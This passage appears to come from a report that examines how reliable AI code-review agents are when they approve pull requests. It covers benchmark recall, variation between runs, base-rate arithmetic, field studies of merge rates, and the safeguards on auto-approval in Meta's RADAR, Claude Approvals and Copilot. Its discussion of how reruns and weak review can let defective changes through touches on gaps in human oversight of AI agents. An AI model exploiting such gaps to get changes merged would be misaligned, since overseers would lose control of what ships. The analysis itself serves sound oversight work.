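Both recall figures are lower than GitHub's, but they aren't closely comparable, because the models were older and each test defines an issue differently. Even the two halves of CodeReviewBench produce different overall rankings. Across the 11 products in both, the precision rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical order. The F1 rankings had a correlation of −0.05, so a product's place in one was no guide to its place in the other. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because recall depends on which problems the test lists. This makes it harder to choose an agent to approve code, since an approval is wrong when the agent has missed a problem.

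The expert list omits 41 concerns that at least three reviewers raised independently, while none of 20 products found six of the issues it does include. Each time experts reviewed the same 50 pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that they were close to finding them all. The recall figures above, like GitHub's, are therefore shares of an incomplete list.

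Like ReviewBench, CodeReviewBench relies on an AI judge. Human experts repeated 125 of the judge's decisions about whether a finding matched something the developer had fixed, and agreed with the judge on 85.6%. That level of agreement is good enough to rank products whose scores are far apart, but not two that differ by a couple of points on a small test.

The most useful result for judging approvals is that F1 was nearly 28 percentage points lower on pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than on those of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall was much lower. The gap was similar for every product. An agent's approval of a very large change is therefore weaker evidence than its approval of a small one, but both count equally under the branch rules.

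### Would a second run give the same verdict?

The multi-reviewer design works only because runs differ, so GitHub's results are evidence that an AI review is not fully repeatable. Benchmarks concentrate on findings and averages, so there is little data on how often the same agent reverses its verdict on the same commit.

Reviewers with identical recall can disagree about most of the pull requests they review. Zhang and colleagues built a simple reviewer and ran it with three different combinations of models on the 50 pull requests. Each version found exactly 48 issues, but they weren't the same 48, and the versions found different numbers of issues in 34 of the 50 pull requests. Because the experiment changed the models between runs, it doesn't measure how much the results vary when the same models are run again.

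When an agent's verdict varies between runs, rerunning it raises the chance that a bad change is approved at least once. As a rough illustration, suppose a change contains one serious bug, and each run independently has a 60% chance of noticing it and otherwise approves. Two runs would then disagree 48% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three runs approves would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

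This can happen without anyone cheating. If the agent reviews every push, a developer who pushes a fix for a typo and then one for a test gives it two more chances to miss the bug. With automatic merging on and all other requirements met, the first approval merges the change. Requiring two separate runs to approve lowers the risk of merging the bug, since both would miss it in only 16% of cases, but the second run adds another chance of a false alarm that holds up a sound change. Further runs don't help if the agent's model never recognises that kind of bug.

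### What an approval means depends on what people submit

To judge how trustworthy an approval is, a team needs to know both error rates and the share of submitted changes that are defective. As an illustration, suppose 10% of 1,000 changes are defective, and an agent rejects 67% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones. The 67% is taken from GitHub's recall estimate for Max, which counts issues rather than whole changes, and the 20% is an assumption.

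1. Of the 100 defective changes, the agent rejects 67 and approves 33.
2. Of the 900 sound changes, it rejects 180 and approves 720.
3. It therefore approves 753 changes, of which 33, or 4.4%, are defective.

The table repeats the calculation for a team that submits fewer defective changes and for one that submits many more.

| Defective changes submitted | Total approved | Defective changes approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Share of rejections that are right |
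|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 791 | About 7 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 10% | 753 | 33 | 4.4% | 27% |
| 50% | 565 | 165 | 29% | 77% |

The agent's error rates are the same in all three rows, so its approval always multiplies the odds that a change is defective by 0.33 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.41. When defects are rare, an approval therefore reduces the risk by somewhat more than half. The remaining risk depends on how likely the change was to be defective before the review.

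In METR's study, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests, which makes the 50% row more plausible. Those changes came from older models, and the maintainers' reasons included poor style as well as faulty behaviour, so the figure is not a defect rate for current agents. But a team that starts sending its reviewer large amounts of AI-written code may move down the table without noticing, because the reviewer hasn't changed.

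In the 2% row, about 94% of rejections are false alarms. People who handle these rejections may soon start overriding them by habit, including the few that are right. A stricter agent would raise more false alarms. In the 10% case, an agent that rejected 80% of defective changes and 40% of sound ones would lower the share of approvals that are wrong only from 4.4% to 3.6%, and it would reject 180 more sound changes.

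The calculation also assumes that the agent catches the same share of defects whatever the team submits. If careful developers have already removed the obvious bugs, the remaining ones may be harder to find, which would make the 0.8% too optimistic. Recall may be higher than 67% on small changes, which would make the estimate too pessimistic.

A low error rate among approvals is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is good. In the team with 2% defective changes, a script that approved everything would be wrong 2% of the time, which is less than half the error rate of the agent's approvals in the team with 10% defective changes.

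## What happens to pull requests that agents review?

Researchers who study AI reviewers in everyday use look at whether the developer changed the code after a comment and whether the pull request merged, because they don't have a benchmark's list of known problems to check the reviews against. GitHub records both outcomes for public projects. Neither directly measures whether the review was right, because developers sometimes ignore good advice, and they close pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code.

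### Comments that lead to code changes

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 most popular AI review actions on GitHub's marketplace as of January 2025. The study found 178 repositories that had set up one of these actions and had at least 50 pull requests, and 22,326 comments from the actions. One action, ChatGPT-CodeReview, posted 19,549 of them. It sent a language model the changes to one file at a time with a short, generic prompt, so it was much simpler than a current agent that can search the whole repository.

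To find out whether developers acted on the comments, the researchers studied 4,486 comments from four actions in 51 repositories. They included only English comments that opened a thread on a pull request that later merged. For comparison, they collected 1,166 comments that people wrote in the same repositories over the same period. They used one language model to identify whether each comment contained a specific suggestion, and another to compare the suggestion with later edits to the file. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models were right 91.5% of the time about whether a developer had addressed a specific suggestion.

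Developers addressed 60% of the human comments, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of the comments from the four actions, depending on the action. Part of the gap comes from comments that nobody could act on, such as summaries of the code or general advice to test it thoroughly. Among specific suggestions, developers still addressed about 79% of those from people and about 9% of those from the actions.

Developers' experience doesn't explain the gap either. Human reviewers commented mostly on the work of relative newcomers, who were also more likely to act on an AI comment. But developers with no more than 30 earlier commits to the project still acted on 80% of people's suggestions and 16% of the actions' suggestions.

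The design of the action made a difference. The most successful one commented on particular lines and used a prompt of more than 400 words, with instructions to avoid generalities. With ChatGPT-CodeReview, developers addressed 12.8% of specific suggestions when someone had to request the review, for example by adding a label, and 6.8% when it ran automatically. Because this was not an experiment, the difference may arise because developers who ask for a review are more willing to act on it. The same action did better with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family (16.4%) than with the older GPT-3.5 (5.5%). Both are far behind current models, so the study's low rates are a poor guide to how AI reviewers perform in late 2026.

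### Suggested edits that reach the main code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studies more recent reviewers. It covers 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. People started 123,393 of these conversations, and AI agents started the rest.

Many of the conversations include a suggested edit, which is replacement code that the developer can commit directly. An edit counted as adopted if a later commit made the line more like the suggestion than like the original, the change survived, and the pull request merged. By this measure, developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 edits that people suggested and 16.6% of the 88,011 that agents suggested.

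Developers adopted roughly 14,500 suggestions from people and 14,600 from agents. But agents also made about 73,000 suggestions that developers did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. An agent can therefore be useful to a project even if developers don't adopt most of its suggestions.

Developers leave agents' suggestions unused for several reasons, and incorrect code is only one of them. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 agent suggestions that had received a reply but weren't adopted. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of them. In another 24%, the developer made a different fix, which implies that the agent had found something worth fixing. Others were unnecessary, clashed with the developer's preferences or had to wait for later work. These shares apply only to suggestions that somebody answered. More than 85% of the conversations that agents started ended after the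 agent's opening comment, and a developer who doesn't reply may have disagreed with the comment or never read it.

Changing a line in response to a review comment doesn't prove that the code improved. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. One agent wrote the code, another reviewed it, and a third revised it in response to the comments. The reviewer flagged legitimate issues, but the average score did not change significantly. In a field study, each comment the third agent acted on would have counted as a success.

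Zhong and colleagues compared the code before and after each adopted edit. Agents' edits added an average of 0.24 lines, and people's added 0.09. Agents' edits also slightly raised a standard measure of complexity, while people's slightly lowered it. These differences are very small, and neither measure shows whether an edit removed a bug.

Counting edits also leaves out much of what human reviewers do. In about 31% of their comments on human-written code, they were trying to understand the change, for example by asking why it removed a test credential. A good answer can resolve such a comment without an edit. Over 95% of the agents' comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement, so counting edits should favor agents, but their rate on this measure was still lower.

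### Merge rates for agent-written and agent-reviewed changes

Nachuma and Zibran (2026) report in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects were merged. The figure covers all of these pull requests, whoever reviewed them, so it is not a success rate for AI reviewers.

AI agents mostly review code from human accounts. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, agents started 154,469 conversations about such code and 928 about pull requests that an agent had opened. In 872 of the 928, the agent was reviewing its own work. AI tools probably wrote some of the code from human accounts too, but GitHub's records don't show when a developer used one.

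The main comparison of merge rates by type of reviewer covers the rarer combination, in which an agent both wrote and reviewed the change. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) used agent-written pull requests from AIDev, the 2025 public dataset that Nachuma and Zibran also used. They selected 2,456 whose reviewers had only commented, without approving the change or requesting changes, because agents reviewing alone had never done anything else. The table groups these pull requests by who reviewed them, and its last column excludes those that were still open.

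| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% | 56% |
| More agents than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% | 81% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 74% |
| More people than agents | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% | 82% |
| People only | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% | 76% |

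Pull requests reviewed only by agents were merged 23 percentage points less often than those reviewed only by people, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. When both people and agents reviewed, the merge rate was close to the human-only rate, and it was sometimes higher when counting only pull requests that had been merged or closed. The low rate is therefore associated with the lack of human reviewers rather than the use of agents.

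The study shows what happened to changes that no person had commented on, but not whether agents approve the right changes, because none of the 281 agent-only reviews contained a verdict.

Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute part of the gap to unhelpful comments. They searched the agents' comments on the 98 closed pull requests for words that suggest an important problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. They call the share of comments with such words the signal ratio. It was 30% or lower in 59 of the 98 pull requests (60.2%).

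This is weak evidence that poor comments led to the closures. The researchers did not score the comments on the 127 agent-only pull requests that merged, and those comments may have been just as unhelpful. They did not score human comments either. A precise comment counts as noise if it uses none of the chosen words. The sample also mixes different kinds of tools. GitHub's security scanner, which does a narrower job than a general code reviewer, was the most frequent reviewer, appearing on 36 of the 98 pull requests.

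### Did the agent-only group start out weaker?

Pull requests that only agents reviewed may already have been less likely to be merged when review began. People might not comment on a plainly unsuitable change, or nobody on the project might have time to look at it.

Nachuma and Zibran's results support the idea that people choose what to review. In their analysis, receiving a review was the strongest predictor of merging, even after accounting for the size of the change and which agent wrote it. They suggest that reviewers put their effort into changes that look viable. If so, a human review is partly a sign that a change was already likely to merge.

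The closure of a pull request is poor evidence that a reviewer found a fault. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 agent-written pull requests that had not merged and looked for the main reason in each case. It found that 228 had closed without any meaningful human involvement. Another 142 duplicated other work, so even an excellent review would not have got them merged, and 99 had failed automated builds or tests. Only 19 failed to merge mainly because the implementation was incorrect.

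The merge rate could also depend on which agent wrote the change. In the AIDev data, 82.6% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex merged, compared with 43.0% of those from Copilot, and Chowdhury and Ferdous did not adjust for this difference. As a rough illustration, a group with 64% Codex and 36% Copilot changes would have a merge rate of about 68%, like the human-only group. A group with 6% Codex and 94% Copilot changes would have a rate of about 45%, like the agent-only group. The mix would have to differ that much to account for the whole gap, but a smaller difference could account for part of it.

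There is less evidence that the projects themselves were neglected. Neglect would explain why agent-only pull requests were twice as likely as human-only ones to still be open. But pull requests with more agents than people were still open just as often, even though someone was clearly paying attention to them. The obvious test would be to compare agent-only and human-only pull requests within the same project, but the study does not do this.

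Sun and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, using human and AI comments from the same repositories. All the pull requests had merged, so neglected projects and abandoned changes cannot explain the gap they found. Their study is therefore better evidence of a real difference between human and AI reviewers, although it covers older AI reviewers.

Human review may also help a change to merge. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests, half of which had merged. In all 30 that merged, the main factor was a reviewer's concrete feedback, which the coding agent then acted on. The sample was small and partly hand-picked, but the finding makes it unlikely that the choice of which pull requests to review is the whole explanation. A project could measure the effect of human review by randomly assigning similar pull requests to human or agent review and then checking the merged code for faults,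 which none of these studies did.

Even a fair comparison of merge rates would not show how good the reviews were. A merge shows only that someone with permission, or an automatic rule, accepted the change. A careless reviewer can have a higher merge rate than a thorough one because it lets more faults through. The problem is worse when an agent's approval is the last requirement for merging, because a high merge rate may then mean only that the agent approves most pull requests.

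### Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer

Anthropic measured its own pull requests and reports much better results for Code Review. As mentioned earlier, it says the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but it gave no sample size or dates and did not define "substantive". Some increase was almost inevitable once an agent reviewed nearly every pull request. The rise means more changes now receive detailed comments, but the figures don't measure how many of those comments were right or led to a fix.

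The company also reported that the agent posted findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Recall in benchmarks is lower on large changes, so more findings on them do not mean that those reviews are more complete.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken its login system. The agent marked the change as critical, and the engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have noticed the problem. Catching one bug like that could save enough money to cover many reviews. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent catches bugs this serious, or how many it missed.

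According to Anthropic, engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. They probably leave many findings unmarked, because if they checked and marked every one, this figure would mean precision above 99%, and the best products in the previous section's tests reached about 75%. For example, if engineers respond to one finding in ten and mark 5% of those as wrong, only 0.5% of all findings are marked wrong. Readers can't judge precision from this figure unless Anthropic also publishes the share of findings that received any response.

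The closest outside evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed a sample of reviews that Claude Code started in public projects. Only 7.3% of those conversations went beyond the opening comment, and 22.5% led to a related code change, compared with 31.2% for AI reviewers overall. The data end in November 2025, before Anthropic released Code Review, and volunteers on public projects may respond differently from Anthropic's engineers. But the sample does show that AI comments usually get no reply, so the absence of a complaint can't count as agreement.

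*Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the share of pull requests passing after one round of review and fixes rose from 65% to 78%, while the average number of reviews needed fell from 2.08 to 1.32. If both figures count rounds in the same way, pull requests that needed more than one review used to take about four on average and now take about two and a half. Razzaq notes that Anthropic measured these results itself and published no precision or recall figures.

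How impressive the 78% is depends on what "passing" means. On the team that builds Claude Code, every finding blocks the merge until a developer either fixes the problem or closes the thread with a reason, according to @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese account of the team's process. If the 78% uses the same rule, it includes pull requests whose developers rejected a finding, whether or not they were right to.

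The pass rate could also rise because the reviewer reports fewer problems, or because developers find them earlier. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writes that most of the team's review now happens before a pull request exists. A second agent checks the diff at that stage, and any bug the developer fixes then will not appear in the later review. That would be a real benefit, but it would come from the earlier check rather than the pull request review.

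Some reviews run much longer than the average. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds overnight. In another case, a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Neither the pass rate nor the number of rounds shows how many faults remained in the code that passed. To show that, Anthropic would have to report the bugs that people found after merging and the share of changes that it later reverted.

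## How do systems that let an agent approve decide what it may approve?

The systems from Meta, Anthropic and GitHub are designed to let the agent approve only changes where a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm. To select those changes, Meta relies mainly on a risk score and the track record of whoever wrote the change, Anthropic on a policy in ordinary language, and GitHub on a list of file paths. Meta has described how its system makes the selection and has published revert and incident figures for the code it approved. The makers of commercial products have published less about both.

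### Meta's RADAR, stage by stage

Meta's system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams and colleagues describe a series of checks that a change has to pass. If it fails any of them, it goes to a human reviewer. If it passes them all, it can "land", Meta's word for merging.

RADAR starts by identifying who or what wrote the change. Changes from people take one route and changes from automated sources take another, because the two differ in risk and volume. There are three kinds of automated source:

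- A deterministic codemod is a script that makes the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. Meta vets the script once, and its changes can then land without any AI review.
- An AI codemod also makes edits in bulk, but a language model writes them, so each may differ. Every change needs its own risk score and AI review.
- A RACER runbook is a standing prompt for RACER, Meta's coding agent, which does chores such as deleting unused code. Its changes need a risk score and AI review too, and the runbook itself must have a good record.

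Some of RADAR's approvals therefore involve no agent. Adams and colleagues don't report how many, or split their results by source.

To land changes without human review, a runbook must then pass the eligibility gates. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, meaning failures in Meta's running services. It also needs few reverts, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of landed changes. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, only the other is eligible. Meta also gives each runbook a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, permanently blocks some that have caused incidents, and excludes any with certain words in its name, such as "test".

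For changes written by people, eligibility depends on the author. Software engineers, data engineers and data scientists qualify, as does anyone who has committed more than ten changes in the past year. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The author must also have an associated on-call rotation, so that someone is responsible for handling problems.

Fixed rules then prevent RADAR from approving changes to open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code that requires additional reviews, no matter who wrote the change. A change from a person must also be the latest version, must not be a draft or have been rejected before, and must not contain phrases or touch files on Meta's blocklists.

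### The risk score and the AI review

Meta's Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model, estimates how likely each change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles, so P50 admits the safest half of changes and P5 admits only the safest 5%.

Changes from people get P5 by default, RACER runbooks with strong safety records get P50, and other AI sources get P20. Meta therefore sets a much looser limit for a proven runbook than for an engineer, probably because a runbook repeats one kind of task, so its past results are a good guide to its next change.

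Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One, which the paper calls OrgA, has relaxed its limits for automated changes so far that it effectively bypasses the score and relies on the AI review. But the paper also lists P50 and P20 as OrgA's thresholds, so it is unclear how much the score restricts automated changes there.

The AI review is the accept-or-reject decision described earlier, which requires a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The agent also compares every edit with lists of safe and risky signals. Safe edits include deleting dead code, adding tests, correcting comments and reorganising code without changing what it does. Risky signals include bugs, security holes, slower performance and large structural changes. Any risky signal disqualifies the whole change, however confident the agent is.

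Adams and colleagues say the agent lets RADAR approve changes that fixed rules might wrongly flag, such as a large but trivial cleanup. But an automated change that enters this pipeline must pass the fixed rules, the risk score and the AI review, so the agent can't overrule the other two. The rules can be looser, though, because the agent also reads the code. It can catch a subtle logic error that a rule about file names would miss.

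The paper lists "deterministic validation" as the last stage before landing but doesn't describe it separately. The term refers to checks that give the same result each time, presumably including builds and tests. The paper does say that a person's change needs its continuous-integration results to be in an allowed state.

In RADAR, an automated change lands after a delay, during which a person can reject it. For a person's change, RADAR has two levels of permission. "Verification" lets the author land the change immediately, with a human review afterwards. "Approval" applies stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't specify, and requires no human review before or after landing. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

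### A deleted function and a new login rule

The table shows how RADAR handles two invented changes. In one, RACER deletes an unused function. In the other, an engineer changes when a user's login expires.

| Stage | Deleting the unused function | Changing when a login expires |
|---|---|---|
| Author and source | RACER runbook | Engineer |
| Eligibility | Clean 60-day record, below its daily limit | Eligible role, with an on-call rotation |
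| Fixed rules | Passes | Passes |
| Risk score | 30th percentile, within the runbook's P50 threshold | 85th percentile, outside the P5 threshold |
| AI review | Dead code removal, confidence 9 out of 10 | Changes behaviour in a sensitive area |
| Final validation | Tests pass | Not reached |
| Result | Lands after the delay unless a person objects | Goes to a human reviewer |

If an engineer had deleted the same function by hand and the change had received the same score, a human would have had to review it, because the 30th percentile is outside P5.

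The harder case is a runbook that deletes code that is wrongly treated as dead, such as a permission check. The source and its record would look the same as before, and the risk score might be similar. Unless a test fails, the AI review is the only stage likely to catch the mistake.

### A fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 (62%). It was reviewing as many as 25,000 a day. After Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes.

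Only 26.31% of changes passed Verification, the route for changes from people, but that is still well above the 5% expected from the default threshold. Either some organisations use looser thresholds, or the calculation leaves out changes that had failed earlier checks.

RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. With this many changes, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

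The paper calculates both rates "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include more than 200,000 changes that RADAR did not land. Some of these may never have landed, so they could not have caused an incident. If Meta counted incidents only from changes that RADAR landed but divided by all the changes it reviewed, the rates are too low by a factor of about 1.6. The correct figures would then be roughly half the revert rate and one thirtieth of the incident rate, which are still large differences.

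### Why low-risk changes look safe under any reviewer

RADAR is designed to take the changes least likely to cause an incident. Because of this selection effect, a fiftyfold gap in incidents does not show that it reviews code as well as people do.

In the paper's example of how the risk score performs, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. These figures allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 10,000 changes and 100 of them cause incidents.

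1. The 1,000 flagged changes include 60 that cause incidents, a rate of 6%.
2. The other 9,000 include 40, a rate of 0.44%.
3. The unflagged group therefore has about one fourteenth of the flagged group's incident rate, even if the same people review both groups equally well.

Suppose an agent takes over reviewing the unflagged changes, and its poor reviews cause incidents to double from 40 to 80. Their incident rate rises to 0.89%, which is still about one seventh of the rate for the flagged changes. A company that published this ratio would appear to have a very safe reviewer, even though replacing people with the agent had doubled the incidents from unflagged changes.

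RADAR selects more strictly than this example does. It usually admits at most half of changes by risk score, excludes sensitive code and favours edits that don't alter what a program does. The difference between Meta's two ratios also fits this explanation. That score mainly predicts incidents, so selecting by it should reduce incidents more than reverts. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR-reviewed changes as "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff".

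According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is ambiguous. This is useful evidence because it concerns what a person would have done with the same change, which is closer to the right comparison. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts reached their judgement, and the experts already knew what had gone wrong. Their review also leaves out faults that developers fixed before they became incidents.

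The ratios do show that selection and review together can keep incidents rare among the changes RADAR handles. A team deciding whether those changes need a human reader would learn more from the number of incidents per 1,000 changes than from a comparison with riskier code, but Meta doesn't publish that number. Meta also releases new code in stages, watches for problems and can quickly undo a change. A team without those protections might suffer more harm from the same approvals.

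### Did safety hold when Meta relaxed the threshold?

Moving the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile let RADAR approve changes that people would previously have reviewed, so it could provide better evidence. If incidents among those changes stayed as rare as before, the agent would probably be an adequate substitute for human reviewers on changes of that kind.

Adams and colleagues conclude that the move increased the number of approvals "without degrading safety". Their published figures can't confirm this, because they give one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,000 changes, before and after the move combined. A combined ratio can hide a large deterioration. If RADAR landed 200,000 changes with 10 incidents before the move, and 130,000 with 20 incidents afterwards, the incident rate would have tripled. The combined rate would be about 0.009%, though, and if the rate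 for other changes is 0.45%, that is still one fiftieth of it.

The paper also omits the approval rate before the move, so readers can't tell how much of the 60.31% came from the new threshold. It reports no statistical tests for this comparison and acknowledges that Meta may have changed its models or rules at about the same time. The evidence is compatible with stable safety but doesn't establish it. Meta could test this by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers. With up to 25,000 changes a day, it has enough volume to detect differences in rare events.

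### What "over 330%" could mean

The paper also reports that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this probably means that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's median about 77% lower. If it means 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. The paper gives no times in hours or days that would show which reading is correct.

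It also reports that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower, which suggests that faster review explains only part of the difference in closing times. Suppose the median human-reviewed change takes 100 hours to close and the median RADAR change takes 23. A change can't spend longer in review than it takes to close, so RADAR's median review time is at most 23 hours. If that is 35% below the human median, the human median is at most about 36 hours. Review would then be at most 13 hours shorter, while closing is 77 hours shorter.

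This check is only rough, because medians don't add up exactly. But the speed comparison has the same selection problem as the safety comparison. RADAR handles simple changes, which need fewer revisions whoever reviews them, so much of the saving may come from the kind of change rather than from RADAR.

### Similar claims from smaller companies

Several software companies have reported good results from approving low-risk changes automatically, but their comparisons have similar weaknesses. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites figures from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. An agent approves more than 19% of Intercom's pull requests without a human reviewer, and developers later revert 0.53% of AI-written code, compared with 5.39% of human-written code. These revert rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not by who approved it. If Intercom gives its agents simpler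 tasks, their code would be reverted less often even with identical review.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* warns that overloaded reviewers start approving changes after a glance. To show that its agent does better, Intercom would need to compare the agent's approvals with those reviewers' approvals on similar changes.

Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a messaging company, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. The time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. The incident record is encouraging, but 500 pull requests is a small sample for measuring rare events. If each pull request had a 0.6% chance of causing an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 500.

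The web-hosting company Vercel uses an agent to label each change as low or high risk. Low-risk changes get automatic approval, while high-risk ones still need a person. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the company checked the labels against its own assessment of risk before relying on them. This check tests whether the agent sorts changes as the company would, but not whether it notices bugs in low-risk changes.

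### Claude Approvals and its policy file

With Anthropic's Claude Approvals, each team decides what the agent may approve by writing a policy file in plain language. Help Net Security reports that the feature turns on when a connected repository has this file on its default branch, normally the main version of the code. An administrator can still disable the feature.

The insurer from the first section might write a policy like this:

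- Approve corrections to documentation if Code Review finds nothing Important.
- Approve new tests if they don't change the code that customers use.
- Require a person from the security team for any change to logins, payments or policyholders' data.

Decisions can draw on Code Review's findings and on classifiers, which are tests that a model applies to each change, such as whether it affects how much a customer pays. Help Net Security reports that teams write their own classifiers in natural language, while The Tech Portal describes them as Anthropic's. The pricing supports Help Net Security's account, because Anthropic charges for the classifiers defined in a policy, based on how much text they process.

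Neither account mentions a separate setting for file paths. A plain-language policy could presumably name a folder, but the team should test whether Claude applies that rule reliably before relying on it. Requiring approval from human code owners, as Anthropic's guide advises, sets a firmer limit for a folder such as payments.

Unlike a list of folders, a plain-language policy can describe what a change does, but a model has to interpret it. The model may interpret a term such as "routine change" differently from the person who wrote the policy, and a small change in wording could alter which pull requests need human review. The policy file also controls later approvals, so the team should require a human owner to approve any edit to it.

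Claude Approvals has no base charge, but if the policy relies on Claude's review, each review costs money, even in observe-only mode. Some organisations can't use Claude Ship, including those with an agreement that Anthropic will keep none of their data and those that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

### From a developer's command to merged code

With automatic merging on, the route to merged code without human involvement, mentioned earlier, would have these steps:

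1. A developer runs the `/ship` command in Claude Code, or an agent opens the pull request itself.
2. Code Review posts its findings.
3. PR Steward edits the code in response, repairs failing checks and pushes new commits.
4. Claude Approvals applies the policy and approves the change.
5. GitHub merges the change once it meets all the branch rules.

After each push, PR Steward posts a comment that explains what it changed and how to undo it, and a developer can stop it by writing `@claude stop`. But these comments protect the code only if somebody reads them before GitHub merges the code. A team that wants time to object needs another requirement that delays the merge, such as Meta's waiting period for automated changes.

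Administrators can set Code Review to Quick, Standard or Deep level for each repository, so two repositories could have the same approval policy but different standards of review. The team should also decide in advance whether the policy allows an approval once the monthly budget for reviews has run out.

### Anthropic's figures from June to September

The main evidence for Claude Ship is Anthropic's report that its Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests between June and September 2026, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%.

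The number of reverts can rise even when the share of pull requests reverted falls. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in the first month and reverted 2% of them, or 20. If it merged 2,000 in the last month and reverted 1.2%, the share would have fallen by 40%, but the number of reverts would have risen to 24.

The share could also fall because the team added many easy changes. In the same example, the original 1,000 pull requests might still have a 2% revert rate, while another 1,000 very simple ones have a rate of 0.4%. The combined rate would be 24 reverts in 2,000 pull requests, or 1.2%, even though the original changes are no safer and the reviewer has not improved.

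Anthropic gives percentages without the underlying counts, and it doesn't separate changes that Claude approved from those that people approved. There is no comparison team, so better coding models or earlier testing could account for some of the improvement. The figures do suggest that the revert rate didn't rise as the team's output grew.

### Copilot's permissions and file paths

GitHub's Copilot relies more on administrators' settings. When GitHub released the approval feature in September 2026, administrators could control it at three levels:

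- Enterprise: keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide.
- Organisation: turn approvals on everywhere, turn them off everywhere, enable them for chosen repositories, or let repository administrators decide.
- Repository: turn approvals on or off, and choose the file paths that Copilot may approve.

Settings at higher levels limit those below, so a repository administrator can't turn on approvals if the company keeps them off for the whole enterprise. If every level allows approvals, the insurer could let Copilot approve changes in the folder that holds its help pages while people continue to approve the portal's code.

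A file path is a clear limit because it doesn't take a model's judgement to tell whether a file is in a folder. It is also crude, because a folder of help pages might contain a script that runs whenever the company publishes them, and a one-line edit to a settings file can cause more damage than a long new page. GitHub's announcement doesn't explain how Copilot treats a pull request that changes files both inside and outside the allowed paths, so a team should test this with a harmless pull request first.

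Within the allowed paths, Copilot still uses its own judgement to decide whether to approve a change. The announcement describes no equivalent of Meta's risk score or of the checks on an author's record. Cursor, a coding-tool company, offers something closer to Meta's design. Its *PR Routing & Approval* describes a feature that uses a risk score, policy files and the findings of AI reviewers to decide whether to approve a low-risk change. The feature can also pick human reviewers based on who owns the code and who has worked on it before.

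New commits cancel Copilot's approval, which prevents someone from getting a harmless change approved and then adding different code under the same approval. The developer can then ask Copilot for a new review, and Copilot may approve again. Cancelling the approval doesn't help if GitHub has already merged the change automatically.

### PyTorch's plan for trusted maintainers

PyTorch is an open-source machine learning library, and some of its developers work at Meta. In its playbook for AI coding, published in May, PyTorch (2026) announced a plan to build an open-source version of RADAR. The project would need a separate system because Meta's excludes changes to open-source code.

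The plan allows automatic approval only for pull requests from maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. A newcomer's pull request would still need a human reviewer, even if it only corrected a comment. Meta includes a much wider group of authors, since ten earlier changes can be enough to qualify. Open-source projects have reason to be stricter because anyone can submit a pull request, while RADAR reviews changes from Meta's own employees.

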